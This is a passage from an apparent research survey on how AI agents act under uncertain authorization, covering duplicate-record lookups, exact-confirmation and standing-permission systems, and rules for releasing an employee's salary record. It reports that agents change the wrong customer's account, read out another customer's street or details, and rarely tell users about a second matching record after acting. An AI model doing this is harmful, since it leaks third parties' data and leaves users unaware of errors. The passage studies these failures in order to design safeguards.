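| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

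Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, so they hadn't simply missed it. But they usually didn't open the second record. They rarely took the action in runs where they opened it, but did so in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't. The agents chose whether to look, so this doesn't prove that looking made them stop. The newest models opened the second record every time and never acted.

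When nothing signalled a second record, the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. The search tool had the same description as a tool that lists every match, so a single result looked like a complete answer, and it would be unfair to call the models careless. The fault lies with the tool, and a better model could avoid the problem only by asking every time.

Adding a line to the prompt that told agents to act only within what the user's words authorize cut the 54% to 9%, but it also made many agents less likely to act in general. Only 7 of the 36 became selective, still acting when one record fitted and mostly stopping when the count showed two. Another 16 acted on at most a quarter of the requests where a single record fitted. When the search returned only the first match, each agent's rate of acting with the extra line differed by at most 9 percentage points between requests with one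 fitting record and requests with two, much as the theorem predicts.

The user's own claims had mixed effects. Among 27 agents that reliably deleted the folder when it was empty, 67% of runs still ended in deletion when the folder's record showed one item and the user hadn't mentioned its contents. This fell to 28% when the user had said "It is empty", apparently because the agents then had something to check. Adding "There is only one" to requests like the one about Sophia Silva had the opposite effect, and the rate at which 18 agents acted despite a count of two rose from 65% to 78%.

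Another experiment made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents. Some agents that had held back now acted more often, but of the 12 that acted after seeing a count, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs. So a designer who relaxes the rules for reversible acts can't rely on the agent to disclose its doubts, and should have the surrounding software disclose them.

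To test whether this matters in practice, Zhao and colleagues took 87 tasks from a customer-service benchmark and added, for each customer, another with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's lookup tool returns the first match. When that match was the added customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

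They compared this tool with three alternatives, using a simulated customer who knew their own street. A tool that returned every match cut wrong-account changes to 4.2%, but the agents revealed details of the other customer in 30% of conversations. Partly masking the addresses cut the changes to 0.9%, but agents read out the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen. The best tool returned no account until the customer gave a street that matched one. It caused no wrong-account changes or leaks, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no double.

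A payroll system with two employees called Maria Gonzalez could ask for a staff number in the same way. The answer has to distinguish between the candidates. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the right account, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have identified it. The street check doesn't replace authentication, because anyone who knows the street can pass it.

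### Exact confirmations and standing permissions

Asking before every act can wear people out, and two designs from 2026 are meant to reduce the number of questions in different ways. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a graph of what the user has authorized, what the agent has learned from trusted sources, and what follows from both. Six operations change the graph. The user can commit to an instruction, approve a group of actions, revise a permission, revoke a permission, or confirm an exact action with its consequences. The sixth operation records an observation, such as the current price of a flight.

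Suppose a traveller sets a limit of $100 and the fare rises from $80 to $120. The graph marks the payment and anything that depends on it as no longer authorized, but doesn't change the status of a fellow passenger's booking. The agent then asks only for what is missing, a higher limit. To confirm an action, the user must see it displayed with its consequences and reply with the exact word CONFIRM. The confirmation is valid for one use, and only if the action hasn't changed. Group approval can cover several bookings, but approving one passenger's seat doesn't approve another's.

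Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models and simulated users on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Two language models judged safety, and a person settled their disagreements. These reviewers found at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 task runs without the graph and in 8 of the 492 with it. Task success stayed the same or rose in five of the six combinations of model and domain.

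The best evidence on how often these rules interrupt the user comes from 936 artificial cases in which permissions or facts change before the agent acts. Each method could receive only a fixed number of missing items, whether approvals from the user or facts from the system.

| Items supplied | Authorization Closure Graph | Starting afresh for the final action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
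| 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 100% | 75.0% |

The percentages are the share of cases that ended correctly and safely. The method that started afresh never acted unsafely, but it used up its questions on things the user had already settled. A method that kept old approvals without checking for changes acted unsafely in 702 cases. The graph depends on developers writing correct rules for every tool, and on an interface that nobody can impersonate.

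*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that lets one consent cover later actions. ConLeash describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does to it. When the agent first tries to search a sales folder, the user can allow only the file in question, the whole folder, or something wider. ConLeash then allows a later call without asking the user again if the call stays within the approved boundary in all four respects. Users can also set absolute prohibitions, such as never sending files from a certain folder to outsiders.

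A language model first classifies each call, and a logic program then makes the final decision. The classification may be wrong, so the decision is certain only if the classification is correct. On 984 partly synthetic task histories, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. On 50 real sessions from software developers, it caught 95.5% of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while Claude Code's auto mode caught 2.1%. This is weak evidence about which is safer overall, because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and they point out that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

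In a study with 16 people, ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls without asking the user again. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under an ordinary "Always Allow" button, but ConLeash limited the scope of each one. Limited standing permissions are a sensible way to reduce prompt fatigue. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. ConLeash can't yet express limits such as "for today".

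The participants were deciding about their own tasks. In the office, the agent's supervisor could approve a boundary that covers the whole payroll folder, but this wouldn't give the agent any employee's consent. Each employee would have to set the boundary for her own file. For something as sensitive as a salary, it is safer to ask the employee to confirm the specific record and bank, and mortgage applications are rare enough that these requests won't tire anyone.

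Exact confirmations can also fail. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that actions which are each permitted can add up to something the user has forbidden. An employee might approve copying her record to a shared folder, and later approve giving the bank access to that folder for another document, which would let the bank see her record too. The paper proposes tracking where data has been and showing the user what the next action would complete. ConLeash similarly keeps treating a file as sensitive after the agent has compressed it.

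### Five cases

The table applies these rules to the salary record in a case where forgery is possible, t is 0.95, and the limits e and o are both 2%. "Ask" means the agent keeps the record and writes to the employee.

| Rule | Clear "yes" | Base rate only | Forged "yes" | Relayed approval | 100 forms, one forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of consent | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep all |
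| Credence of at least t | Send | Send | Send | Depends on what consent is | Send all |
| Confirmation on file, channel error at most e | Send | Ask | Send | Ask | Ask all |
| Credence of at least t and a response from her | Send | Ask | Send | Ask | Send all |
| Credence of at least t and override rate at most o | Send | Ask | Send | Ask | Ask all |
| Knowledge for irreversible acts, credence for others | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep all |
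| Look or ask | Send | Ask | Send | Ask | Ask all |

The employee has replied with a clear "yes" to a message that names her record and the bank. In the company where 97% of employees agree, the agent's credence in her consent is about 0.9994. Every rule allows the agent to send the record except the two that require knowledge of consent. The agent doesn't meet that requirement because someone could have forged the same reply.

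When the agent has only the base rate, its credence is 0.97, so the pure threshold lets it send everyone's record and override every refusal. The other rules that use probability stop it because no confirmation is on file, because the employee herself hasn't responded, or because the override rate would be 100%. Under the look-or-ask standard, her consent is still an open question.

The agent can't tell a forged "yes" that passes all the checks from a genuine one, so the verdicts are the same as for the clear "yes". The rules that limit e or o at least cap this at 2% of refusals. Strictly, the look-or-ask standard forbids the act because the employee never answered, but an agent trying to follow the standard can't know that. Only the two knowledge rules avoid the error.

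In the relayed case, the employee's software assistant reports that she approves. On the figures given earlier for such reports, the agent's credence that she consents is 0.995 if her attitude is enough and 0.90 if she has to address her consent to the company, so the pure threshold gives a different answer on each account. Under both the confirmation rule and the rule that requires a response from her, the assistant's summary isn't enough, but her own signed confirmation would be, even if the assistant passed it on. The agent can't show that it meets the override limit, because nobody has measured how often the assistant reports approval from employees who object. Under look-or-ask, the agent hasn't asked her.

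If the agent knows that one of 100 forms is forged but not which one, its credence for each employee is 0.99, and each has a form in her name. That satisfies both the pure threshold and the rule that adds a response from her. But the employee who never agreed has a form just as the other 99 do, so having a form no longer distinguishes her from them, and the 0.99 is now a base rate. If the agent sends all 100 records, its override rate within the batch is 100%, which breaks the limit o. The channel's error limit e fails for the same reason. Under look-or-ask, the firm's report refutes the claim that all the forms are genuine.

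A designer who averaged this batch with years of clean ones might still calculate an error rate below 2%. The specification should therefore suspend use of the measured rate as soon as somebody reports a fault in the channel. The agent can then ask all 100 employees again by a route the forger doesn't control, and send the records of those who confirm.
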